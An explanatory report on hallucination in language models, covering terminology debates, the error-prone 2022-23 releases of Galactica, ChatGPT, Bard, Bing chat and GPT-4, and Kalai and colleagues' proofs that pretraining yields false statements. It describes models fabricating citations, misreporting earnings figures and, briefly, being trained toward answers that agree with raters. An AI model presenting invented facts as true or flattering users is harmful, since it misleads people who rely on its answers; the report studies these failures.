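# Hallucination in early language models, and the criticism of their early release

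## What is a hallucination?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. The word spread quickly after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public and many people began asking it questions. Its answers were fluent and confident, but some were false. Developers have since made such errors rarer but have not eliminated them. OpenAI wrote in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that its GPT-5 model had significantly fewer hallucinations but still produced some.

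Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich with a doctorate in physics, ran one of the early tests. She asked ChatGPT about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had invented, to see whether the program could tell what exists from what does not. The answer was so specific, and its citations looked so respectable, that she checked whether the phenomenon might be real. She found that the citations named well-known physicists, but the publications did not exist. WHYY's *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you*, an NPR story from December 2022, includes her account and also reports that users first saw a warning that ChatGPT "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information".

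ChatGPT runs on a large language model (language model for short), a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The program assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word based on the text so far, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A basic language model writes only this way, without looking anything up.

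Developers build such a program in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text. OpenAI points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. During post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, partly by having people rate its answers and adjusting it toward the answers they like. A rater can tell at a glance whether an answer is clear and polite, but needs longer to find out whether a physics paper exists. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews research which found that raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

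This helps explain the answer Kubacka received. The words "cycloidal", "inverted" and "electromagnon" all appear in real physics, and physicists define terms and cite one another in regular ways. A model that has learned those regularities can produce a paragraph that reads like physics about almost any phrase. Readers take a person's fluent, detailed writing about an obscure subject as a rough sign of knowledge because it is hard to fake, but a language model's false sentences are as polished as its true ones.

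### Kinds of false output

The clearest example of a hallucination is an invented fact. OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, who was one of the researchers. It gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three different wrong dates.

Repeating a misconception is different from inventing a falsehood. A model that tells a user that cracking the knuckles causes arthritis is repeating a claim that many people believe and many web pages contain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing, and cites TruthfulQA, a set of test questions that draws out familiar human misconceptions. A model can give the same wrong answer each time, so asking again does not expose errors of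 this sort.

The false source can also be deliberate. A researcher named Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease, "bixonimania", and put out fake papers about it, so unlike Kubacka's electromagnon, it had sources, though bad ones. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained that she gave the disease a fake university and a fake researcher to make it look credible. Although the papers mention "Star Trek" and "The Simpsons", Futurism reported that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search engine Perplexity all treated the disease as real.

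Fabricated references are a kind of invented fact, but they deserve their own name because a careful reader would use references to check everything else. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* describes a study in which Gravel and colleagues asked ChatGPT medical questions and found that 41 of the 59 references it gave, or 69 percent, were fabricated. Most of the fabricated references included real details, such as the names of researchers in the right field and a reputable journal, but the paper itself did not exist.

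The last kind occurs when the model is working from a source document. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives the example of a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source says 2019. Researchers call a hallucination "intrinsic" when it contradicts the source, as this one does, and "extrinsic" when it adds something the source neither supports nor denies, such as a claim that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. The added claim may well be true. Both kinds count as unfaithful because the source doesn't support them, whether or not they are true.

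### Abstention, calibration and retrieval

ChatGPT could have told Kubacka that it had no information on any such phenomenon. Declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", is called abstention. It is easy to overdo. A model that declines every question makes no mistakes but is useless, so a model has to abstain on the right questions.

For that, a model needs some measure of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 80 percent to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them will be correct. Calibration is different from accuracy, since a model that gets 30 percent of questions right and assigns 30 percent to every answer is perfectly calibrated but usually wrong. Müller and colleagues review evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated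 on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But they add that calibration is a property of the model's internal probabilities, which users do not automatically see. A confidently worded paragraph may therefore rest on a guess to which the model assigned a probability of 20 percent.

Retrieval is meant to reduce hallucination by giving the model outside documents or web pages to draw on when it answers. An early public example is the chatbot in Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021). The program generated a search query, read the results, placed what it found before the conversation so far, and wrote its reply from both. Facebook, now Meta, reported that this cut hallucinations from 9.1 percent to 3.0 percent, but did not specify in its announcement what the percentages measured. Later work has also found that retrieval reduces errors without eliminating them. A model can still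 misreport the contents of a reliable page, or accurately repeat false claims from an unreliable one, as happened in the bixonimania episode.

### How the word reached chatbots

"Hallucination" was originally a technical term for something desirable. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces an early use to computer vision in 2000, where researchers applied it to software that sharpened a low-resolution image, or filled in a missing part of one, by adding plausible detail.

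By 2017, machine translation researchers were using the idea of hallucination to describe output that read smoothly but had nothing to do with the sentence it was supposed to translate. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word's use from there. Translation researchers studied how small changes to an input sentence could lead to unrelated output. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied the word to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. As language models grew more capable and people began asking them questions without supplying a document, the meaning shifted from "unsupported by the source" to "false".

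The newer sense had appeared in corporate publicity by July 2021, when Facebook AI Research announced its chatbot BlenderBot 2.0. It wrote that models "infamously hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they confidently state "information that isn't correct". The sentence referred to OpenAI's GPT-3 and the first BlenderBot, although some later accounts treat it as a warning about BlenderBot 2.0. The company presented the new chatbot as an improvement but admitted that some hallucinations remained. The press took up the word after ChatGPT was released, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense in 2023.

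The older senses of the word are still in use, and Liu and colleagues give an example of the confusion this causes. A model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might call it correct. A claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no definite meaning until someone settles which of them is right.

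They propose that testers always state their standard of truth. The tester names a reference world, which might be a document, a database or the actual world, and specifies which part of it the model can see and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This clears up a good deal, though perhaps not enough to justify the word "unified". If the source document is the reference world, the added sentence about Chinese vaccine trials is unknown, so it would not count as a hallucination. Yet the summary researchers had been calling such unsupported additions hallucinations.

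### The dispute over the word

Psychiatrists use "hallucination" to mean a vivid perception without an external stimulus. Language models do not perceive anything, so the word is wrong in its clinical sense. A critique in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, which Maleki and colleagues discuss, calls it a misnomer. Šekrst likewise notes that, so far, the models' errors correspond to no underlying mental state.

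Some critics prefer "confabulation". *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) explains that the medical term describes patients who produce false memories without trying to deceive. The word doesn't imply perception, but it keeps the idea of filling gaps in a way that sounds sincere, which fits Kubacka's electromagnon fairly well. It still borrows from a disorder of human memory. Farquhar and colleagues, whose error-detection method Terven and colleagues describe, use the word more narrowly, for arbitrary wrong answers. In that sense, Kalai's three dissertation titles look like confabulations, but the knuckle-cracking answer does not.

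Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, proposed "bullshit" as an alternative term in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They took it from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom the mark of bullshit is indifference to the truth. This distinguishes it from lying, since a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They separate hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which is not. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If the program has no intentions, they argue, then it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they are those that suit its design, and its designers built it to produce text that resembles human writing, not to convey truths. Such text will often be true because human writing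 often is.

This account is right that there is no separate episode in which something goes wrong. "Hallucination" suggests a lapse in a system that otherwise sees the world clearly, but the process that produced the electromagnon also produces correct answers. Nothing in that process checks whether the text is true, an argument that Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* makes for general readers. The word can also steer people toward a remedy. Anyone who thinks that a chatbot misperceives will try to connect it to better sources, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater expected to help little. They were too pessimistic, given what retrieval has achieved since.

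The argument by cases is also weaker than it looks. The philosophers concede that a rock has no intention to convey truths either, so they have to add that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to them, objects that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that is not an agent. And "indifferent to truth" describes a bare text predictor better than it describes some later systems, which can check whether their answers are true, though at present unevenly. Terven and colleagues gave a language model a separate component that estimates whether each candidate answer is correct and holds back the doubtful ones. On one set of trivia questions, this system released more answers than a simpler confidence filter did, and 14.5 percent of them were wrong, compared with 23.0 percent for the simpler filter. On a second set of questions,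 it still scored worse than a system that never answered.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, "not even in a metaphorical sense", because the human mind is the wrong comparison. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, go further and object to saying that these systems "make up" facts or make "mistakes", arguing that such language masks the systems' limitations. They have a point, but following their advice leaves few ordinary words for describing the problem. They later suggest "undesirable output", which is hard to misread as a claim about minds but is broad enough to include insults and dull poems as well as false statements.

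A more political complaint is that the word shifts blame. According to a commentary from the United Nations University, it "lets developers and companies off the hook" because it presents a fabrication as a quirk of the software. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), call the mechanism "strategic polysemy", the use of a term in a narrow technical sense and a broad human sense at the same time. The worry is reasonable, but a new word would do little to relieve it, because a company could just as easily blame its software for confabulating.

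"Hallucination" has become the standard term anyway, among both researchers and journalists, and avoiding it would make most of the research harder to follow. This report uses OpenAI's definition, a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. As used here, the term implies nothing about perception or a mind. It applies wherever the falsehood came from, so both the knuckle-cracking answer and the electromagnon count. "Factual error" is broader and also covers false statements that a model hedges or that nobody would believe. An "unfaithful output" is one that departs from its source document, whether or not it is true. For example, a summary that corrects a wrong date in its source without saying so is unfaithful but not a hallucination.

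## What was released in 2022 and 2023, and what did it get wrong?

Between November 2022 and March 2023, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each introduced a system built on a language model, and OpenAI also introduced a second, stronger one. All of these systems hallucinated. In most cases the developer had warned of this, sometimes in more technical detail than its critics did.

### Galactica

On November 15, 2022, Meta launched a website where anyone could try a demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists. Meta had built the model with Papers with Code, a project that collects research papers and their software. VentureBeat (2023) reports that Meta advertised Galactica's ability to "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and write scientific code.

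Most language models learn from huge, unsorted collections of web pages, which contain a good deal of misinformation. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) trained their model on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, of which 48 million scientific papers made up 83 percent. They thought the model could store and combine scientific knowledge, and that it might replace search engines as the way people reach the literature. They also used Galactica to help write the paper, including to suggest missing citations.

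References caused much of the trouble. During training, the team enclosed each citation in a pair of special markers, so that a researcher could later supply a passage and have the model fill in a paper to cite. The model did this by predicting text, as it did everything else, and it did better than search tools that look papers up in a stored collection. But unlike those tools, which can only return papers in their collection, a model that writes out a title and an author's name can produce a combination that nobody has published.

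The team's own results were a reason for caution. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the largest version of Galactica picked the right answer to 26 percent of the questions, compared with 21 and 19 percent for two general-purpose models. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the score was still low and concluded that bad training text was not the whole problem. Under future work, they wrote that language models needed a layer to verify their output and that developing it was "critical for production applications", but Meta opened the demonstration without one.

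Every Galactica output came with a warning in fine print: "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." Experts quoted in AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* were still concerned. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tested Galactica on subjects he knew well and found the answers wrong or biased every time, though they "sounded right and authoritative". When he asked about building realistic 3D figures of clothed people from a picture or video, Galactica made up a paper and a matching software repository, and credited the paper to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. It credited another made-up paper to Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google. Black expected scientists to cite such papers and others to copy the citations, giving Pumarola and Alldieck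 credit for work they never did.

Other critics responded just as quickly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, judged 85 percent of the information in a Galactica biography of him wrong, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the behavior "entirely predictable". Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that the demonstration returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", as Vice reported. Meta had apparently screened it for sensitive topics without also screening it for accuracy.

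Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the model on Twitter. He compared it to driving assistance, saying it would not write a paper for you but would "greatly reduce your cognitive load" while you wrote one (quoted in Towards AI). According to AI researcher Andrew Ng's *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022), LeCun also argued that people had long worried about the misuse of language models and that it largely hadn't happened. Black, who thought the danger was already present, wrote that realistic but wrong text would slip into scientific submissions and that a warning about hallucination would not remove it.

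LeCun was answering people who feared deliberate abuse, while Black was at least as worried about honest scientists who would paste in a plausible reference without looking it up. The driving comparison doesn't settle that worry, because a driver can see the car drifting out of its lane, but an invented reference looks like a real one. A writer who has to look up every reference saves little effort.

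Meta took the Galactica demonstration down early on Thursday, November 17. By most accounts it had been online for three days, though Ng counts two. LeCun complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it" and added, "Happy?" The models themselves remained available to researchers.

A year later Ross Taylor, the paper's first-named author, gave an account that Willison (2023) reproduces. Taylor wrote that the team had eight people, about a tenth of the number on comparable projects, and that under the workload they "lost sight of the obvious". They had released a base model, without the post-training that makes an assistant. The demonstration was partly meant to show them what scientists would ask a language model, because such requests are useful in post-training. They had also assumed that four disclaimers about hallucination would be enough for people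 to accept the model "warts and all". Taylor conceded that the team should have known better, but also complained that journalists had asked Galactica about matters outside its domain. That complaint is only partly fair, because Galactica also invented papers when Black asked it about research in his own field.

Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" with a low-key release, and that people had wrongly expected a product. Their expectation was understandable, because Taylor and colleagues had written that they expected language models to be the next interface to scientific knowledge, and Meta had invited the public to try one. Pineau also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, a claim that the TruthfulQA scores slightly support. When Meta released its next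 language model, Llama, in February 2023, it required researchers to fill out a form to get access, which LeCun blamed on the reaction to Galactica. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to download Llama on the message board 4chan.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, thirteen days after Meta withdrew its demonstration. OpenAI had trained a model from its GPT-3.5 series to act as an assistant, using conversations that human trainers wrote and ranked. The company called the release a "research preview", made it free, and wrote that ChatGPT could "admit its mistakes" and "challenge incorrect premises" (OpenAI, 2022).

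As an illustration, OpenAI asked two models about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, a model closely related to ChatGPT, replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then played along by imagining his surprise at the skyscrapers. Kubacka's electromagnon was also a false premise, but ChatGPT did not challenge it. Almost any reader would catch the false premise in OpenAI's example, but users most need help with premises they can't check themselves.

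OpenAI acknowledged this elsewhere in the announcement, where the first limitation it listed was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. When the model learned from trainers' rankings, there was no source of truth to check its answers against. Training it to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Having people write sample answers for it to imitate also caused problems, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the trainers wrote down what they knew. For example, a trainer who supplies an obscure date may teach a model that doesn't know the date to give one anyway.

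ChatGPT's statements that it did not know something were also unreliable. OpenAI noted that the model could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

The chatbot's own site warned only of occasional errors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a blunter warning in December 2022, when he wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT was good enough at some things to give a misleading impression of greatness, and that relying on it for anything important would be a mistake.

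People found errors in ChatGPT almost at once. Kubacka's test dates from the first weeks, and within days of launch Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned answers written with the chatbot. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, ChatGPT was not much more intelligent than earlier versions of GPT-3 and made the same kinds of mistakes. Use still grew quickly, and the magazine reported more than a million users within a few days. VentureBeat gives an estimate of 100 million monthly users after two months, and 100 million weekly users by November 2023.

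OpenAI left ChatGPT online and asked users to report bad answers, with a contest that offered up to $500 in credits for its software. It also kept changing the model. When it introduced GPT-4 the following March, it compared the new model with three earlier versions of ChatGPT and said the GPT-3.5 models had been getting better at avoiding hallucinations.

Galactica and ChatGPT both hallucinated, yet Galactica lasted three days while ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing services ever. The difference was partly technical, since Meta had published a bare text predictor and OpenAI had trained its model to hold a conversation. Expectations also mattered, because a scientist who asks for references needs them to exist, but many people could enjoy a chatbot without believing it. Ng thought that widespread distrust of Meta had also played a part, and that a lesser-known or more trusted company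 would have had more leeway. All of these explanations could hold even if ChatGPT was no more accurate than Galactica. OpenAI wrote in the launch announcement that human feedback had substantially reduced "harmful and untruthful outputs", but gave no figure for how many untruthful ones remained.

### Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, the company wrote that Bard drew on the web to provide "fresh, high-quality responses". Google was opening it to "trusted testers" first and to the wider public some weeks later. It planned to combine the testers' feedback with its own checks so that answers would meet "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". Google called the service experimental but, unlike OpenAI, did not mention in its announcement that the chatbot might state falsehoods.

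One use Google suggested for Bard was explaining new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old, and it showed a request of this kind in a Twitter advertisement. The South China Morning Post reported that Bard's answer credited the telescope with taking the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. This was wrong, because the Very Large Telescope in Chile had photographed such a planet in 2004, before the James Webb telescope launched in 2021.

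Reuters was the first to report the mistake, on Wednesday, February 8. Human writers then made errors of their own in describing it. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, wrote that Bard had credited the Webb telescope with discovering the first exoplanet, and that the Chilean telescope had discovered it in 2004. Astronomers had been discovering exoplanets since the 1990s, and 2004 was the year of the first picture of one.

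Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that Wednesday. The headline of Olson's NPR report, *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023), attributes the whole loss to the error. Coulter and Bensinger were more careful in their Reuters report, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. They wrote that the shares fell by as much as 9 percent, and that a company event had also disappointed investors, who worried that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the error about the telescope. A false sentence about astronomy does a search company little harm in itself, so investors were presumably reacting to what they thought it revealed about Google's readiness.

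The following Monday, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that the company had hesitated to announce a competitor to ChatGPT because of mistakes like this one. Gordon quotes him: "You don't want to put a system out" that gives wrong information. Google still opened Bard to the public in March.

### Bing chat

On February 7, the day after Google's announcement, Microsoft introduced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chat feature. It ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft (2023) described as "more powerful than ChatGPT" and more accurate than GPT-3.5. Bing also used retrieval, which should have made it less likely to invent information, and it listed its sources. Microsoft promised "complete answers". It also advertised a feature in its Edge browser that would summarize a long financial report and compare the main points with a competitor's figures in a table.

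Microsoft wrote in its FAQ that Bing "will sometimes misrepresent the information it finds", and warned of responses that sounded convincing but were inaccurate. On the welcome page, it told users that "surprises and mistakes are possible". The Jamaica Observer's *New Microsoft Bing will sometimes misrepresent the info it finds* (2023) quotes both passages.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, demonstrated the financial feature at the launch event. He asked for the main points of the latest earnings report from Gap, the clothing company, and then for a comparison with Lululemon, another clothing company. Kniskern reports in *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report* that Mehdi said the searches were real but that Microsoft had recorded them the day before. The company therefore had a day to compare the answers with the reports.

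Apparently nobody made the comparison beforehand. About a week later, Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher who studies search engines, published one on his blog as *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023).

| Figure | Bing's answer | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
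| Gap, outlook for net sales | Growth in the low double digits | Decline in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

Bing put the wrong label on 37.4 percent, which Gap's report gives as the gross margin before adjustment. Brereton could not find 5.9 percent or $0.42 anywhere in the report. Both kinds of error are unfaithful outputs, and retrieval did not prevent them. The sales forecast is probably the worst error, since it turned an expected decline into growth.

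Brereton found other problems in the demonstration. Bing described a Mexico City nightclub as popular with young people, although he could find no review of it more recent than 2016. It also listed a "short cord length of 16 feet" as a drawback of a cordless handheld vacuum cleaner. He had to qualify this criticism because a corded version exists under the same name, and Bing had apparently described that version while citing a page about the cordless one. Gordon reported that CNN also found Bing attributing answers to sources that did not contain the information.

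Brereton's own findings contradict his conclusion that Bing was "incapable of extracting accurate numbers from a document", since Bing had correctly reported Gap's net sales and Lululemon's cash and inventory. Kniskern points out that Brereton also had no complaint about the first three searches in the demonstration. Mixing right and wrong figures is still a problem, because a reader who has to open the report to learn which are right has gained little from the summary. The wrong figures also looked ordinary, which may be why they went unnoticed through a recording, a rehearsed presentation and several days of press coverage. They were harder to check than the claim about the Webb telescope, because checking Bing's table meant reading two earnings reports rather than doing one search.

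Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism, tested Bing on news that month and also found important errors in confident answers. Willison noted at the time that one answer dated a train derailment in Ohio to February 9 instead of February 3.

Microsoft did not dispute the errors in its demonstration. A spokesperson said the company expected mistakes "during this preview period" and needed feedback to fix them. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, Microsoft wrote that it planned to give the model four times as much grounding data (the retrieved text an answer is supposed to be based on) for questions such as those about figures in financial reports. This would help if the model had received only part of Gap's report, but would help less if it had the right line and misread it. Microsoft was also considering a switch to let users choose between precise and creative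 answers.

In the same review, Microsoft reported that 71 percent of users had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up". This measures satisfaction and is poor evidence of accuracy, since a user who had asked about Gap and received Mehdi's neat summary might well have approved of it. Microsoft had also learned that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended.

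Microsoft kept the preview open. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, later said in remarks published by Microsoft that the company had expected new challenges and had planned an incremental release to learn from early users. On launch day, Microsoft had said it would expand the preview to millions of people within weeks.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, but some of the public had already used it in the new Bing. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing* (2023) confirms that the new Bing had run on GPT-4 from the start. The wrong figures for Gap and Lululemon therefore came from an early version of the model that OpenAI was now presenting as a large improvement.

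GPT-4 was by many measures an improvement on earlier models. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 percent. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model for dangerous behavior before its release. On hallucination, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had "similar limitations to earlier GPT models" and was "not fully reliable". It advised great care where mistakes would have serious consequences, and suggested having people check the output or avoiding such uses altogether.

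On OpenAI's main measure of factual accuracy, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model. The company used nine sets of questions that it had written to trip models up, and counted an answer as accurate if it agreed with an ideal human response. The gain is large and held across all nine subjects, but it does not mean that GPT-4 hallucinated 19 percent less often. It also doesn't show how often ordinary users would meet a false answer, because they don't choose their questions to cause errors. The test was internal, and OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor how it had put together the training data. Outsiders could try the model, but they had little information to help them explain its errors.

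OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on TruthfulQA. After pretraining alone, the model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came with post-training. One of the remaining errors that OpenAI published was on a question asking for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name was Elvis. GPT-4 chose Presley, whose father was not an actor. The correct answer was Perkins. This error is more like the knuckle-cracking answer than the electromagnon, because the model gave a familiar association despite a detail in the question that ruled it out.

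Although post-training made GPT-4 more truthful on one test, it made the model's confidence a much poorer guide to its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where the pretrained model had been well calibrated. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 could be "confidently wrong in its predictions" and did not take care to check its work when a mistake was likely.

In a safety document published with the report, OpenAI also warned that a model's remaining hallucinations can become more dangerous as it becomes more truthful, because people come to trust it and check it less. Later models have hallucinated less, but a low overall rate can still hide problems. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, points out that a model's answers to some kinds of factual question may still change with the wording or from one attempt to the next.

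## Why do language models state false things?

Meta's researchers trained Galactica on carefully chosen text, and it still did badly on a test of common misconceptions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that pretraining pushes a model toward false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which published an earlier version in September 2025.

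Their proof covers only the pretrained model. Why errors survive post-training is a separate question, with less clear-cut answers.

### Judging a statement and writing one

A pretrained model assigns a probability to any text, so people can use it to classify statements by counting those above a chosen probability as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing a model this way. Half of the test statements are true, in the same proportions as in the kind of text the model learns from, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Roughly speaking, the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate on this test, so a model that does badly on the test must also write falsehoods.

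The link is useful because statisticians have spent decades working out why classifiers make mistakes, and their explanations now carry over to generated text. The exact result, Theorem 1 in the paper, is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error. For hallucinations, that means a plausible text with at least one falsehood in it.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The cut-off is a probability of 1/|E|.
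- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. There are usually many more ways to be wrong than right, so the ratio is small.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take every statement above the cut-off, add up the probabilities the model gives them, and compare the total with how often those statements occur in the source of the training text. δ is the difference.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. One kind is accepting a false statement because it is above the cut-off. Each such statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the false statements share half of the test equally. The model generates each one with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test.

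Some true statements fall below the cut-off, so the judge rejects them. Suppose these make up 30 percent of the source text, and so 15 percent of the test. A calibrated model must also put about 30 percent of its probability below the cut-off. The true statements there can take up very little of it, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30 percent therefore goes to false statements, again about twice the judge's error.

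The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. It misjudges all the true answers, which make up half the test, and none of the false ones, so err_iiv is one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model names a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7 percent.

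The result would mean little if pretrained models had a large δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that they do not, because pretraining gives a model a better score the more probability it assigns to the text it is learning from. If a model gave its high-probability statements too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities down or up slightly would improve the score, so training tends to remove the difference. The researchers also cite evidence that pretrained models are well calibrated in practice, including OpenAI's published results for GPT-4.

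When 365 dates are equally likely, a model that gives each one the same probability is perfectly calibrated, but the date it states will almost always be wrong.

The proof applies to any model fitted to the statistics of a body of text, whether or not it writes one word at a time. Another possible explanation for false statements is that a model writing one word at a time has to continue with something once it has produced "Adam Kalai was born on". OpenAI rejected this explanation in the 2025 version, noting that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

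### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough English can spell words correctly in a sentence nobody has written before. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so training on a million of them doesn't help a model predict the next one. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary and prove a more specific result about them, Theorem 3.

In their setting, each question has one correct answer, which chance has picked from a fixed set, and there is only one way to write it. Saying "I don't know" always counts as valid. A question is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Then, with a probability of at least 99 percent:

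err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The share of facts that a model has seen only once helps predict its errors on facts it has never seen. This follows from the work of the mathematician Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet in the log is about 20 percent. In the same way, the singleton rate estimates how often a model will meet a question whose answer is not in its training data.

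The training data contain nothing about the answer to such a question, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the answer as if it were picked at random after training ended. The model's judgments are fixed by then, so on average it misjudges half of the test for that question. Theorem 1 doubles that rate, which makes the model's error rate roughly equal to the share of questions whose answers are missing from the training data.

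The short version of the theorem understates how much the correction terms matter. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20 percent, each person has 364 possible wrong dates, and the model is perfectly calibrated, the term 2/|E| subtracts about half a percentage point. The term that depends on N subtracts much more when there is little data.

| Training examples | Reduction for sample size | Errors are at least | A calibrated model can keep errors to |
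|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | No bound | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The last column comes from the other half of the theorem, which gives an upper limit on the error rate of a model trained in one particular way. That model memorizes every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the source text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. So with 100 million examples, the best possible calibrated model gets between 18.0 and 20.1 percent wrong.

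Kalai and colleagues write that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. The first figure, the singleton rate, is a share of training examples rather than of people. A data set with eight mentions of Einstein's birthday and one each for two strangers has a singleton rate of 20 percent, although two of the three people in it appear only once. The predicted error rate applies when users ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them, so users who mostly ask about obscure people will see many more errors.

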